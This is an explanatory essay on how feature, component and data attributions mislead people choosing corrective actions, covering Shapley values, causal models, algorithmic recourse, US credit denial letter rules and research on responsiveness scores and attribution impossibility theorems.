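# When attributions mislead attempts to correct AI systems

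## Attributions, corrective actions and causal models

In machine learning, an attribution is a score for how much an input feature (an applicant's income, a word in a prompt), a component inside the model, or a training example contributed to a model's output. Attributions come from interpretability research, which tries to explain why models produce the outputs they do. People also use them to choose a corrective action, a change that they hope will bring about a different outcome, but the change often fails to do so. The researchers who have examined this failure most closely study advice to people rejected by automated systems, such as credit applicants. They blame the lack of a causal model, a description of how changing one thing affects everything else.

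Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan after a statistical model scores her application. The bank's letter lists the factors that counted most against her: low income, a high card balance and a short credit history. She wants to be approved next year and must decide whether to look for better-paid work, pay off the card or just wait. Suppose also that an engineer's company runs a language model, a program that generates text one word or word fragment at a time, and it keeps giving customers wrong advice about refunds. The engineer has a tool that ranks the model's internal components by how much each contributed to a wrong answer. He could suppress the top-ranked component, change some of the model's stored numbers, or remove the training documents that look responsible and train the model again. Both people know what contributed to the result, but neither has a prediction of what will happen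 if they act on that information.

### What an attribution can point to

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han et al., 2025) sorts attribution methods by what they score. Feature attribution scores the parts of an input, and the natural response is to change the input, for example by paying down a balance or rewording a prompt. Component attribution scores parts of the model, from single neurons to whole layers. The natural response is to steer the model (add to or subtract from its internal signals while it runs) or edit it (change selected stored numbers). Data attribution scores training examples, and the obvious response is to delete the bad ones and retrain.

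The mathematics is much the same in all these cases, which is the main claim of Zhang and colleagues. One technique is to remove something and see what changes. Researchers cover part of an image with a grey square, ablate a component (set its contribution to zero or to its average), or drop one training example and retrain the whole model. Retraining takes a full training run per example, so most practical data attribution methods estimate the result instead. Another technique uses gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a very small change. Gradients take little compute, but a corrective action is rarely a very small change. A third technique is to fit a simple linear model to the complicated one and take the scores from its coefficients.

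### Shapley values

The best-known feature attribution method, SHAP, comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It borrows a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Here the players are the input features and the winnings are the prediction. Write $N$ for the set of all $d$ features and $v(S)$ for the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present, shifted so that it is zero when none are. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is then

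$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The bracket is the change in the output when feature $i$ joins the features in $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly those features come before $i$ when all $d$ features are added one at a time in random order. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in the output when $i$ is added, taken over every possible order.

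*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) illustrates the rule with a model that multiplies two features, A and B. Both equal 1, so the output is 1. If an absent feature counts as 0, the output stays at 0 when the first feature is added and rises to 1 when the second is added. Each feature is added second in half of the orders, so each gets ½. If A instead counts as 1 even when it is absent, adding it never changes the output, and B gets all the credit. Changing the reference point therefore changes the attributions, even though the model and the prediction stay the same.

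Every Shapley attribution depends on a choice like this about what it means for a feature to be absent. One option is to fill in the absent feature with values from other people in the data, regardless of the features that are present. Specialists call this the interventional version, a slightly misleading name because it changes only the model's inputs and nothing in the applicant's life. The other option is to fill in only values that typically go with the features already present. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two options give the same result only when the features are independent, which income and savings are not.

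The method is appealing partly because Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that split a prediction into one additive term per feature, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The terms add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. None of these conditions concerns what happens when a person acts. For a linear model with independent features, the Shapley value is the feature's weight times its distance from the average. Suppose each £1,000 of income is worth two points and the average applicant earns £40,000. An applicant who earns £30,000 then gets −20 for income. This number compares her with the average applicant, but it doesn't show what score she needs for approval or whether she could earn more.

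### Observing a value and setting it

A structural causal model is a set of variables plus equations describing how each one depends on its immediate causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as an example. The gas level depends on the knob and on whether the gas is connected, the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and how well the meat cooks depends on the flame and on whether the meat is on the grill. Intervening on a variable means overriding its equation and leaving the others unchanged. If someone pours kerosene into the grill and lights a low flame with a match, "flame = low" replaces the equation for the flame. The meat comes out rare, but the knob stays where it was, because intervening on the flame doesn't change the things that normally cause it.

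This makes setting a value different from observing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a numerical example. Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on 20% of days and cannot tell when. On those days she has a 90% chance of grabbing a banana on the way to work and, separately, a 90% chance of a migraine. On other days both chances are 10%. Bananas have no effect on migraines.

Suppose a colleague sees her eating a banana. She eats one on 26% of days (18% of all days are deficiency days with a banana, and 8% are other days with a banana), so the chance that this is a deficiency day is 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69. The chance of a migraine is therefore 0.69 × 0.9 + 0.31 × 0.1, or about 0.65. On a day without a banana, it is about 0.12. If the colleague instead hands her a banana every morning, whatever her potassium level, the banana is no longer evidence of a deficiency. The chance of a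 migraine is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, the same as if he took all her bananas away.

In symbols, with $K$ for the deficiency, $B$ for the banana and $M$ for the migraine, the model starts as

$$P(K, B, M) = P(K)\,P(B \mid K)\,P(M \mid K),$$

and setting $B$ from outside deletes the middle factor, because potassium no longer has any say in whether she eats a banana. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes $P(M \mid do(B))$ for the resulting probability, to keep it apart from the ordinary conditional probability $P(M \mid B)$. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain the distinction in terms of populations. Conditioning narrows attention to the cases in which the variable happened to take that value, while intervening asks what would happen across all cases if somebody gave it that value.

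### Contribution, output and condition

Suppose now that an app forecasts Cheryl's migraines using only whether she ate a banana. It forecasts well, putting the risk at 65% after a banana and 12% otherwise, with an average of 26%. Three questions about the app have different answers, and many mistakes in acting on attributions come from answering one and assuming that this settles the others.

The banana contributed to this output. Its Shapley value is 0.65 − 0.26 = 0.39, which is correct because nothing else went into the forecast. Skipping the banana would change the output, lowering the forecast to 12%, but the change that would affect the migraine itself is treating the potassium deficiency. Potassium is not an input to the app, so no attribution over the app's inputs could include it, however accurate the method.

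The last two questions have different answers whenever a model relies on a symptom. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, imagine a hospital that screens visitors with a model predicting whether they have Covid. A visitor with a cough can take cough drops and get in while remaining just as infectious. Researchers in strategic modelling, the study of how people respond to prediction rules, call this gaming. Gaming changes only the prediction, while improvement also changes the real condition. Making the model ignore symptoms is not a simple fix, because symptoms are often highly predictive and the screening may be worse without them. König and colleagues add that gaming is not always wrong, since what some predictors do justifies gaming them.

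Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, mention that borrowers can raise a credit score by opening dummy credit card accounts, which does nothing for their ability to repay. If enough people do this, the score predicts repayment less well, the lender retrains the model, and dummy accounts no longer raise the score. The engineer's evidence can also improve without the underlying condition improving, although that condition is harder to define than ability to repay. He has the model's answers to test questions, but he cares about how it will answer customers. A change that corrects the refund answer only for the phrasings he tested improves the test results and little else.

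### Algorithmic recourse

Algorithmic recourse is a person's ability to get a better automated decision by changing things about themselves. The idea grew out of a legal argument about whether the European Union's data protection law gives people a right to an explanation. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed counterfactual explanations, which identify a small change in the inputs that would have produced a different output, with all other inputs held constant. For example, a rejected applicant who earns £30,000 might learn that they would have been accepted if they earned £45,000. These explanations don't describe the model's inner workings.

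Wachter and colleagues wanted such statements to help people understand a decision, give them grounds for contesting it, and show them what to change for next time. They were explicit that the method needs no knowledge of causal relations in the world. That is a strength when someone contests a decision, because the statement is only about the model and anyone with access to the model can check it. When people use the statement to decide what to do, however, holding their other circumstances constant is a problem, because changing one circumstance tends to change others (a raise, for instance, usually brings higher savings).

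Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, turned the search for useful advice into an optimisation problem. Write $x$ for the person's features and $a$ for a set of changes to them. The task is to find the cheapest $a$ that flips the decision:

$$\min_a \; \text{cost}(a; x) \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x + a) = +1 \;\text{ and }\; a \in A(x).$$

The set $A(x)$ contains only feasible changes. For example, a person cannot get younger, and can gain a doctorate but not lose one. If no feasible change flips the decision, the person has no recourse under that model. As Ustun and colleagues note, attribution methods cannot show that a person has no recourse, because they do not search over feasible changes.

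Their formula still adds $a$ to $x$ as though no other feature would change. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, replaced that addition with an intervention in a structural causal model. Their method infers a person's unobserved background circumstances from her observed features, overrides the equations for whatever she plans to change, then runs all the equations forward to get the features she would end up with. The predictive model then scores those features. Counterfactual explanations and simple addition give the right answer only if the features she changes have no effect on her other features. König and colleagues also included the real condition as a variable in the causal model, so their method searches for actions that improve that condition, with approval expected to follow.

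All of this requires knowing the causal model. The full equations are hard to obtain in lending or medicine. If only the graph of which variables affect which is known, and there are no hidden common causes, König and colleagues can still estimate an action's average effect on a group of similar people, but not its effect on the particular applicant.

### Inside a language model

The engineer's choices need some description of the machine. A language model first cuts its text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each one into a long list of numbers. As *From Directions to Cones* (2025) lays out, *From Directions to Cones* (2025) being a study of how such models represent facts, that list then passes through a series of layers, each of which adds something to it. For the token at position $i$, layer $l$ computes

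$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i^{(l)} + \text{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i + \text{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i).$$

Attn is the attention part of the layer, which moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. MLP, short for multi-layer perceptron, works on each token separately. After the last layer, a final step converts the list into a probability for every possible next token.

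The numbers in these lists are activations, which the model computes anew for every prompt. The weights are the numbers inside Attn and MLP that determine what each layer adds. Training sets them, and they stay the same across prompts. Steering changes activations and ends when the engineer switches it off. Model editing changes weights, so it affects every later prompt that uses them, including prompts nobody considered. Removing training data and retraining can change any weight in the model.

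Because layers only ever add, researchers treat the running list as a shared channel, called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes its content at any layer as the original token's numbers plus everything that components have written so far, ignoring some rescaling. Later components read this sum, so removing one contribution also changes what they write, and dividing the output into a share for each component can therefore mislead. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) discusses the hypothesis that some later components exist partly to erase what earlier ones wrote, with some evidence from a small model. The primer also notes that the stream's size grows roughly exponentially from layer to layer, so an addition of fixed size makes a proportionally smaller change in later layers.

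A direction is a particular pattern across the numbers in the stream, and an activation can contain more or less of it. An activation is commonly viewed as a combination of many such directions, each standing for a feature useful for the model's task. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin et al., 2026) sets out this view for image models. One way to find a direction is to compare activations on examples that have the feature with activations on examples that lack it. The engineer can then add the direction while the model runs, or use it to guide a change in the weights. A model can have more feature directions than there are numbers in the stream. The directions then cannot all be independent, and pushing along one also pushes somewhat along others.

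## Credit denial letters built from attribution scores

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give their "principal reasons" for denying credit. Within 30 days of receiving a complete application, a lender must tell the applicant its decision and, if it denies credit, either state its reasons or tell her that she has a right to them. The reasons must be specific. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, notes, quoting the regulation, that a lender can't simply say that an applicant "failed to achieve a qualifying score".

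Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official commentary on Regulation B, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons a lender gives for denying credit must accurately describe factors it actually scored. The lender must include every principal reason, even one whose connection with creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant, such as the age of her car. The CFPB doesn't require a fixed number of reasons, but thinks that more than four are unlikely to help. Lenders don't have to explain how or why a factor counted, so they can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". An applicant can therefore learn which facts counted without learning which way they should change, or by how much.

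The commentary also describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. Both suit a scorecard, in which each factor earns points and the total decides the application. The lender picks the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average, either for all applicants or for those whose total was at or just above the pass mark. Any other method that produces substantially similar results is also acceptable.

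Because a scorecard is a sum, a factor's Shapley value is this same difference between the applicant's points and the average. SHAP therefore seems like a natural extension of the old method to models that aren't sums. In a blog post about AI models, however, the CFPB noted that its examples date from 1982 and that it may be unclear how they apply to current models.

### The rules in force in 2026

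The CFPB used to have more guidance on algorithms. In circular 2022-03, it took the position that lenders may not use complex algorithms that leave them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, as ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) reported. Another circular, CFPB (2023), dealt with lenders who use AI and pick their reasons from the checklist on the Bureau's sample forms, even when nothing on it fits.

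Neither circular is in force. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents (*Withdrawn Guidance*). The Bureau said in its Federal Register notice (2025) that it now wanted to issue guidance only where necessary and where it would reduce compliance burdens. It also described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". Consumer lawyers can still use the withdrawn interpretations in court, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025).

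The duty to give reasons comes from the Act and the regulation, so it survived the withdrawal. It also seems to have survived a change to Regulation B that the CFPB finalised in April 2026, effective 21 July. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists three principal changes, none of which concerns denial letters. CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation, last checked for updates on 24 August 2026, still contains the instructions for the letters. Under those instructions, for instance, a lender whose real reason is missing from the sample form should add it, or tick "other" and explain.

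*CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), a column in a mortgage trade magazine, mentions a new circular from May 2026, numbered 2026-03. It sounds so similar to the withdrawn circular 2022-03 that the number may be an error.

### From scores to reasons

Lenders typically fill the list by scoring each feature with SHAP or LIME and converting the top-scoring features into standard phrases. LIME fits a simple linear model that approximates the lender's model near one applicant's data. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) accept that this practice can identify genuine principal reasons, but they object that it also produces "reasons without recourse", meaning factors that contributed to the denial but that the applicant cannot use to reverse it.

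To measure how often this happens, they defined a responsiveness score. Write $x$ for the applicant's features, $f$ for the lender's model and $A_j(x)$ for the set of feasible changes that start from feature $j$. The score is

$$\mu_j(x) = \Pr\big(f(x + a) = \text{approve} \;\big|\; a \in A_j(x)\big),$$

with every feasible change equally likely. In other words, it is the share of feasible changes to one feature that turn the denial into an approval. A change may bring along others that follow automatically (a longer account history also makes the applicant older).

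The calculation starts from the reachable points, which are all the versions of the applicant that changing one feature could produce. Cheon and colleagues give the example of a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor. She could reduce her loans to two, one or none. The model approves her with two loans or none but, oddly, not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. The only possible change to the guarantor feature is to find one, which would get her approved, so that feature scores 1. Her age has no reachable points, so it scores 0.

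For real data, someone first has to specify which changes are feasible. Age cannot change at will, the number of late payments is a whole number, and a person who owns her home is not also a renter. If the features are discrete, an optimisation program can list every reachable point. For continuous features such as income, Cheon and colleagues drew 500 random points per feature. If none of the 500 leads to approval, they can be about 99% confident that at most 1% of the feasible changes would lead to approval.

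A high score doesn't mean the change is easy. The formula gives a raise of $50 the same weight as a raise of $5,000, and a lender rarely knows which the applicant could get. A score of zero is more informative, because Cheon and colleagues ruled out only changes that are impossible for everyone. If no change to a feature leads to approval within those loose limits, none will within an applicant's tighter ones, provided the reachable points include all the knock-on effects of each change. When every feature scores zero, either the applicant must change at least two features together or the model will reject her whatever she does.

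### Letters for three groups of borrowers

Cheon and colleagues used three public datasets. One, from the credit scoring company FICO, contains 5,842 applications for home equity lines of credit, which are loans secured on the borrower's house. Another, a German dataset from 1994, covers 1,000 credit applicants. The largest covers 120,268 borrowers and comes from a competition called Give Me Some Credit. The researchers turned most amounts into yes-or-no features, such as whether monthly income is at least $5,000, so that they could list every reachable point.

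On each dataset they trained a logistic regression (a weighted sum of the features, converted into a probability), a random forest (an average over many decision trees) and an XGBoost model (trees built in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones). They then generated letters for everyone the models rejected, each giving up to four reasons.

They first worked out how much even a perfect list could help rejected applicants. With logistic regression on the FICO data, the lender would reject 56.1% of applicants. Of those, 41.0% could get approval by changing one feature, 36.8% would have to change two or more together, and 22.2% had no path to approval. The share with no path depended heavily on the model. On the same data, it was 31.3% for the random forest and 53.1% for XGBoost. Rejected applicants in the other two datasets had better prospects. A single change was enough for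 48% to 74% of them in the German data, depending on the model, and for 72% to 93% in Give Me Some Credit.

The actual letters did much worse than a perfect list. For logistic regression on the FICO data, 77.3% of SHAP letters and 92.7% of LIME letters listed no feature that would have worked by itself. Those percentages make the attribution methods look worse than they are, though. No list of single features could have helped the 59.0% of rejected applicants who needed joint changes or had no path. (A letter counts as a failure even if it happens to list two features that would work together.)

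The fairer comparison is among the 41.0% who did have a feature that worked, since a letter could have helped only them. SHAP letters missed that feature for 45% of them (18.3 of the 41.0 percentage points), and LIME letters missed it for 82%. So on the FICO data, most of SHAP's failures come from the model and the format of the letter, while LIME's choice of features accounts for more than a third of its failures.

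In the German data, the attribution methods are mostly at fault. Nearly three quarters of rejected applicants had a feature that would have worked, but no SHAP letter included one. The table gives Cheon and colleagues' results for logistic regression on all three datasets. The last two columns show the results when they listed only changeable features.

| Dataset | Rejected applicants who could succeed with one change | SHAP letters with no working feature | LIME letters with no working feature | SHAP, changeable features only | LIME, changeable features only |
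|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO | 41.0% | 77.3% | 92.7% | 70.3% | 76.8% |
| German | 74.2% | 100.0% | 91.7% | 65.1% | 59.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 72.4% | 46.8% | 65.5% | 33.1% | 56.0% |

Dropping unchangeable features is the obvious repair, and it helps most in the German data, where only 9 of the 36 features can change and the original lists had little chance of including one. On the FICO data, it rescues only 7 in 100 SHAP letters, and 0.2% of the repaired letters consisted entirely of features that worked. The filter still keeps features that people can change in principle but that wouldn't help a given applicant, perhaps because she is already on the right side of the threshold or because the change isn't big enough to get her approved.

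Letters built from responsiveness scores listed only working features for every dataset and model in the comparison. This shouldn't count as a finding, because the method lists a feature only if it works. On the FICO data with logistic regression, such letters would go only to the 41.0% who have a working feature, and would list 2.3 features on average.

The exact percentages also call for caution for other reasons. No real applicant tried to follow any of these letters, so "working" means only that the model's prediction would change. The FICO data also include a risk estimate from an external source, which Cheon and colleagues treat as unchangeable, although paying off debts might well improve it. If so, fewer than 22.2% of the rejected applicants had no path to approval.

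### How much to change, and in which direction

A feature can work and still mislead an applicant who doesn't know what to do with it. To study this, Cheon and colleagues reused the Give Me Some Credit dataset, kept amounts such as income as continuous numbers, and trained a new XGBoost model, which rejected 23,459 people.

Credit utilisation, the proportion of available credit that a person is using, appeared in 32.3% of the SHAP letters. Changing it could have brought approval in only 10.7% of those cases, and sometimes only if it changed to particular values. One applicant was using 99% of her credit, and the model would have approved her below 50.4% or between 65.1% and 67.7%. Cutting her utilisation to 66% would have got her the loan, but cutting it further to 55% would not.

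Income appeared in 48.1% of SHAP letters. Changing it could have led to approval in 20.6% of those, but in 10.7% of cases the applicant would have needed to earn less. An applicant who sees "monthly income" in a denial letter would normally try to earn more, yet one person with a monthly income of $4,100 could get approval only by earning at least $581 less.

Fewer than 7% of the SHAP and LIME letters listed even one feature where a change worked on its own, kept working beyond some threshold and had to be in the direction people would expect. No letter listed only features that met all three conditions.

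The problem is partly due to the model. XGBoost splits each feature at many thresholds, and a narrow band of approval may reflect little more than a few borrowers in the training data. Cheon and colleagues point out that a linear classifier such as logistic regression would avoid the problem, because raising a given feature would always move the prediction in the same direction. The basic form of their own score doesn't avoid it. Income would count as responsive for the person who has to earn less, and a list that only named the responsive features would also lead that person to try to earn more. The list would need to give amounts and directions, which the commentary allows lenders to leave out.

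### Why a contribution can be large and useless

Another example from Cheon and colleagues shows how a feature can contribute to a denial and still be no help in reversing it. The data cover 160 past borrowers and two features: whether a person is at least 60 years old and whether she has at least 60,000 in savings. Of the 40 younger borrowers with high savings, 30 repaid. In each of the other three groups, most did not. The most accurate model therefore approves younger people with high savings and rejects everyone else.

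The model would reject a 65-year-old with low savings because of her age, no matter how much more she saved. If approval counts as 1 and denial as 0, the average output is 40/160, or 0.25, and hers is 0. Shapley values split this difference between savings and age by averaging over the two orders in which the features can be added. If her savings come first, they lower the output from 0.25 to 0, and adding her age changes nothing. If her age comes first, it accounts for the whole drop. Each feature therefore gets −0.125, and her letter would give low savings as much weight as age.

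That calculation is correct. Low savings do lower the output for the average applicant, who may be young, and their entire Shapley value comes from the ordering in which savings are considered before her age is known. But she has to act at her actual age. An attribution compares her with a reference group, whereas to decide what to do, she needs to compare her present situation with the ones she could reach.

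This also explains how letters can fail with a model as simple as logistic regression. In such a model, a feature that counted against the applicant is on the wrong side of the average, and moving it towards the average always improves her score. The letter fails when she can't change the feature, or can't change it enough to reach the pass mark.

With curved models, the sign of an attribution can mislead as well. Suppose a lender computes

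$$g = x_1 - x_2^2,$$

where $x_1$ is points for income and $x_2$ is the applicant's card balance in thousands of dollars, and approves anyone with a score of at least 5. An applicant with 16 income points and a balance of $4,000 scores 16 − 16 = 0. If she pays her balance down to $3,000, she scores 7 and gets the loan. A higher balance always lowers the score.

Because $g$ is a sum of separate terms, the Shapley value of the balance is its own term minus the average of that term in the reference group:

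$$\phi_2 = -4^2 - \mathbb{E}\big[-x_2^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[x_2^2\big] - 16.$$

For balances spread evenly between $a$ and $b$, the average of $x_2^2$ is $(b^3 - a^3)/(3(b - a))$. If the reference group has balances between $2,000 and $5,000, this average is 13 and the Shapley value is −3. If the balances run from $2,000 to $8,000, the average is 28 and the Shapley value is +12. The lender's formula, the applicant and the effect of paying down the card are the same in both cases.

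A lender can easily face this choice between reference groups under Regulation B. Suppose applicants just above the pass mark have balances between $2,000 and $5,000, while applicants in general have balances between $2,000 and $8,000. Both groups are acceptable comparisons under the commentary. If the lender compares the denied applicant with people just above the pass mark, her balance counts against her and can appear in the letter. If it compares her with all applicants, her balance counts in her favour and is left out of the letter, even though paying off $1,000 of it would get her the loan.

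### An impossibility theorem

The sign problem is not peculiar to SHAP or to a badly chosen reference group. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a theorem that covers every attribution method with two properties. The method must be complete, which means that the attributions add up to the difference between this output and the average output in the reference group:

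$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)].$$

The method must also be linear. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution must be what it would be if its function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a popular method that adds up the model's sensitivity along a straight line from a reference input to the real one. The card balance example relied only on these two properties, so any complete and linear method would give −3 and +12.

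Imagine someone who wants to choose between two hypotheses about how a model behaves near one applicant, for instance that raising a feature raises the output or that it lowers it. She knows the attribution and may apply any rule to it, but she knows nothing else about this particular model. Write "spec" for the probability that she accepts the first hypothesis when it is true, and "sens" for the probability that she rejects it when the second is true, in each case for the model on which her rule does worst. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

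$$\text{spec} \le 1 - \text{sens}.$$

Someone who tosses a coin instead of using the attribution gets 0.5 for both, which already reaches the limit. In the worst case, then, the attribution is no better than guessing.

The theorem requires the class of possible models to be rich enough to combine the local behaviour in question with a simple shape made of straight pieces elsewhere, which neural networks of reasonable size can do. Some of the reference data must also lie outside the neighbourhood she is asking about. Linear models are not rich enough, and for them attributions do reveal how the output responds.

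The proof relies on the fact that a rich model's output can change far from the applicant while its behaviour near her stays fixed. For example, the output near her might fall as the feature rises. Raising or lowering the output elsewhere changes the average over the reference group, and because the attribution method is complete and linear, the feature's attribution must change too. A large enough change can produce any attribution without altering the model's behaviour near the applicant.

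We can do the same with a model whose output rises near the applicant, changing it elsewhere until its attribution matches the falling model's. A person who sees only the attribution can't tell which model she has. Unlike the card balance example, where a different reference group changed the same model's attribution, the proof keeps the reference group fixed and changes the model in places that don't affect this applicant.

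A theorem about the worst model doesn't prove that attributions are useless for the models lenders train, because ordinary training might never produce the awkward shapes in the proof. One answer from Bilodeau and colleagues is an analysis of a very simple family of curves, $ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn at random, which is too limited for the main theorem to apply. Even there, under mild conditions on the reference data, the sign of a complete and linear attribution gives the wrong direction between a quarter and half of the time.

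They also ran experiments on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten neural networks and picked 20 examples. They varied one feature at a time, by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and checked whether the attribution predicted which direction raised the output more. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simple gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images.

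This is compatible with the FICO letters, where LIME did worse than SHAP, because the two studies set different tasks. LIME describes how the model behaves near the applicant's current data, which helps predict the effect of a small change. A rejected applicant needs to know whether a change she can actually make will get her approved, and that may require a large change.

The FICO letters based on logistic regression were wrong about what people can change and by how much. The theorem doesn't explain those failures either, because logistic regression already fixes the direction in which each feature works. Lenders with more complicated models have both problems.

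### Running the model instead

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on altered inputs until the answer is clear. They worked out the cost for the question of whether a feature matters at all. Suppose the output can change by at most $L$ for each unit of change in the input, and the feature counts as important if the output moves by at least $\varepsilon$ when the feature changes by up to $\delta$. Testing $n$ random values never gives a false alarm, and it detects an important feature with probability

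$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five runs of the model are enough for a 92% chance of detection. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can vary together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that it takes roughly 20,000 runs to have just over a 90% chance of detection.

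A responsiveness score applies the same idea to denial letters. To find which feasible changes to a single feature would lead to approval, the lender runs its own model on the reachable points. Most of the work is deciding which changes are feasible, since the lender already has the model and each run takes little compute. Joint changes, which 36.8% of rejected FICO applicants needed, are harder to check because the number of combinations grows quickly.

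### Errors and discrimination

Denial letters should be judged by more than whether they help people get approved next time. Cheon and colleagues list two other purposes. A letter can reveal that the lender relied on false information or that a protected characteristic influenced the decision. For both purposes, what contributed to the denial matters more than what the applicant can change.

Suppose a letter lists "delinquent credit obligations" but the applicant has never missed a payment. She can see the error and dispute it. A list based on responsiveness would probably have left this item out. In the Give Me Some Credit data, Cheon and colleagues mark a history of late payments as unchangeable, so the feature scores zero and never appears on the list. That makes sense for real late payments, which nobody can undo. But a lender can correct a false record, and doing so might reverse the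 decision straight away.

Similarly, age always has a responsiveness score of zero, so a letter based on these scores would never list it, even if the applicant's age led to her denial. A letter based on SHAP scores could at least include it.

This is a good defence of listing contributions, but it doesn't justify every use of SHAP. The top four scores still depend on the reference group, and a letter that lists only those four won't show an error in the fifth-largest factor. If the applicant finds an error, the lender can enter the correct value and run the model again to see whether it would have changed the result.

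A single letter is also weak evidence of discrimination. A lender can leave race out of its model and still use features that stand in for it, and one applicant's letter won't show that people like her do worse as a group. Cheon and colleagues suggest using audits and less discriminatory models to address discrimination. In the United States, the April 2026 rule removes one legal reason for lenders to use either. It expressly ends what Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* calls the "effects test", under which a lending policy could break the rules because of its unequal effects, even if nobody intended them. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations have challenged the rule in court in their *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026).

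Cheon and colleagues present responsiveness scores as a replacement for SHAP and LIME in these letters, and they suggest that lenders could withhold explanations from people whose predictions cannot change. Withholding them would be hard to reconcile with the commentary. A lender may not omit a principal reason just because the applicant can't change it, and people with no path to approval have the same right to reasons as everyone else. It seems better for the lender to send the principal reasons with a separate list of changes that would lead to approval, including the amount and direction of each. If the list is empty, the lender would tell the applicant so plainly.

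## Loan applicants who follow the advice

Suppose a lender sends an applicant a list of changes, any of which would lead to approval, and she makes one of them. The list is right about the model, which would approve her if nothing else in her application changed. She can still be worse off than she expected, because the change may alter other things about her, it may get her approved without making her more likely to repay, or the lender may have retrained the model by the time she reapplies.

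### A raise that also changes savings

Karimi and colleagues imagine a lender that approves anyone for whom

$$\text{salary} + 5 \times \text{savings} \ge 225{,}000,$$

with both amounts in dollars. An applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in savings. Her score is 200,000, so she is 25,000 short. A counterfactual explanation changes one feature and holds the other fixed, so it would tell her to earn $100,000 or to have $30,000 in savings.

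In this example, however, people save 30% of their salary. The structural equation is

$$\text{savings} = 0.3 \times \text{salary} + U,$$

where $U$ covers everything else that affects a person's savings. The applicant's current figures give $U$ = 25,000 − 22,500 = 2,500. If $U$ stays the same and her salary rises to $85,000, her savings rise to $28,000 and her score is 85,000 + 140,000 = 225,000. She needs a raise of $10,000, not $25,000, because each extra dollar of salary adds one point directly and another 1.5 points through savings. (The equation leaves out time. She would need about a year on the new salary to put the extra $3,000 aside.)

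Here the counterfactual explanation asks for too much. At $100,000 her savings would reach $32,500 and her score 262,500, so the advice works but may put her off trying. The error is worse when the side effect is unfavourable. Suppose the better-paid jobs are all in a city with high rents, and write $c$ for the change in her savings per extra dollar of salary. The raise she needs is then

$$\Delta = \frac{25{,}000}{1 + 5c}.$$

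With $c = 0.3$, she needs a raise of $10,000, and with $c = 0$ she needs the $25,000 given by the counterfactual explanation. With $c = -0.1$, she needs $50,000. Below $c = -0.2$, no raise is enough, because every extra dollar of salary lowers her score. If $c = -0.3$ and she moves to the city to earn the recommended $100,000, her savings fall to $17,500 and her score falls to 187,500, which is lower than when she started.

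Karimi and colleagues give a farming example of the same problem. A team wants a higher yield from its rice paddy, and its main choice is where to plant. A counterfactual explanation might recommend higher ground, but if the temperature drops by 1°C for every 100 metres of elevation, the predicted yield may not change. In the loan example, advice to add $5,000 to savings would avoid this problem because savings affect nothing else.

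The causal model also has to represent whether an action overrides existing causes or adds to them. A greenhouse overrides the effect of elevation on temperature, whereas an insulin injection adds to the insulin already in the blood, and the body goes on regulating the total. Likewise, if the applicant's family gives her $5,000 and she keeps saving 30% of her salary, the gift adds $5,000 to the equation for her savings and leaves the rest of the equation unchanged.

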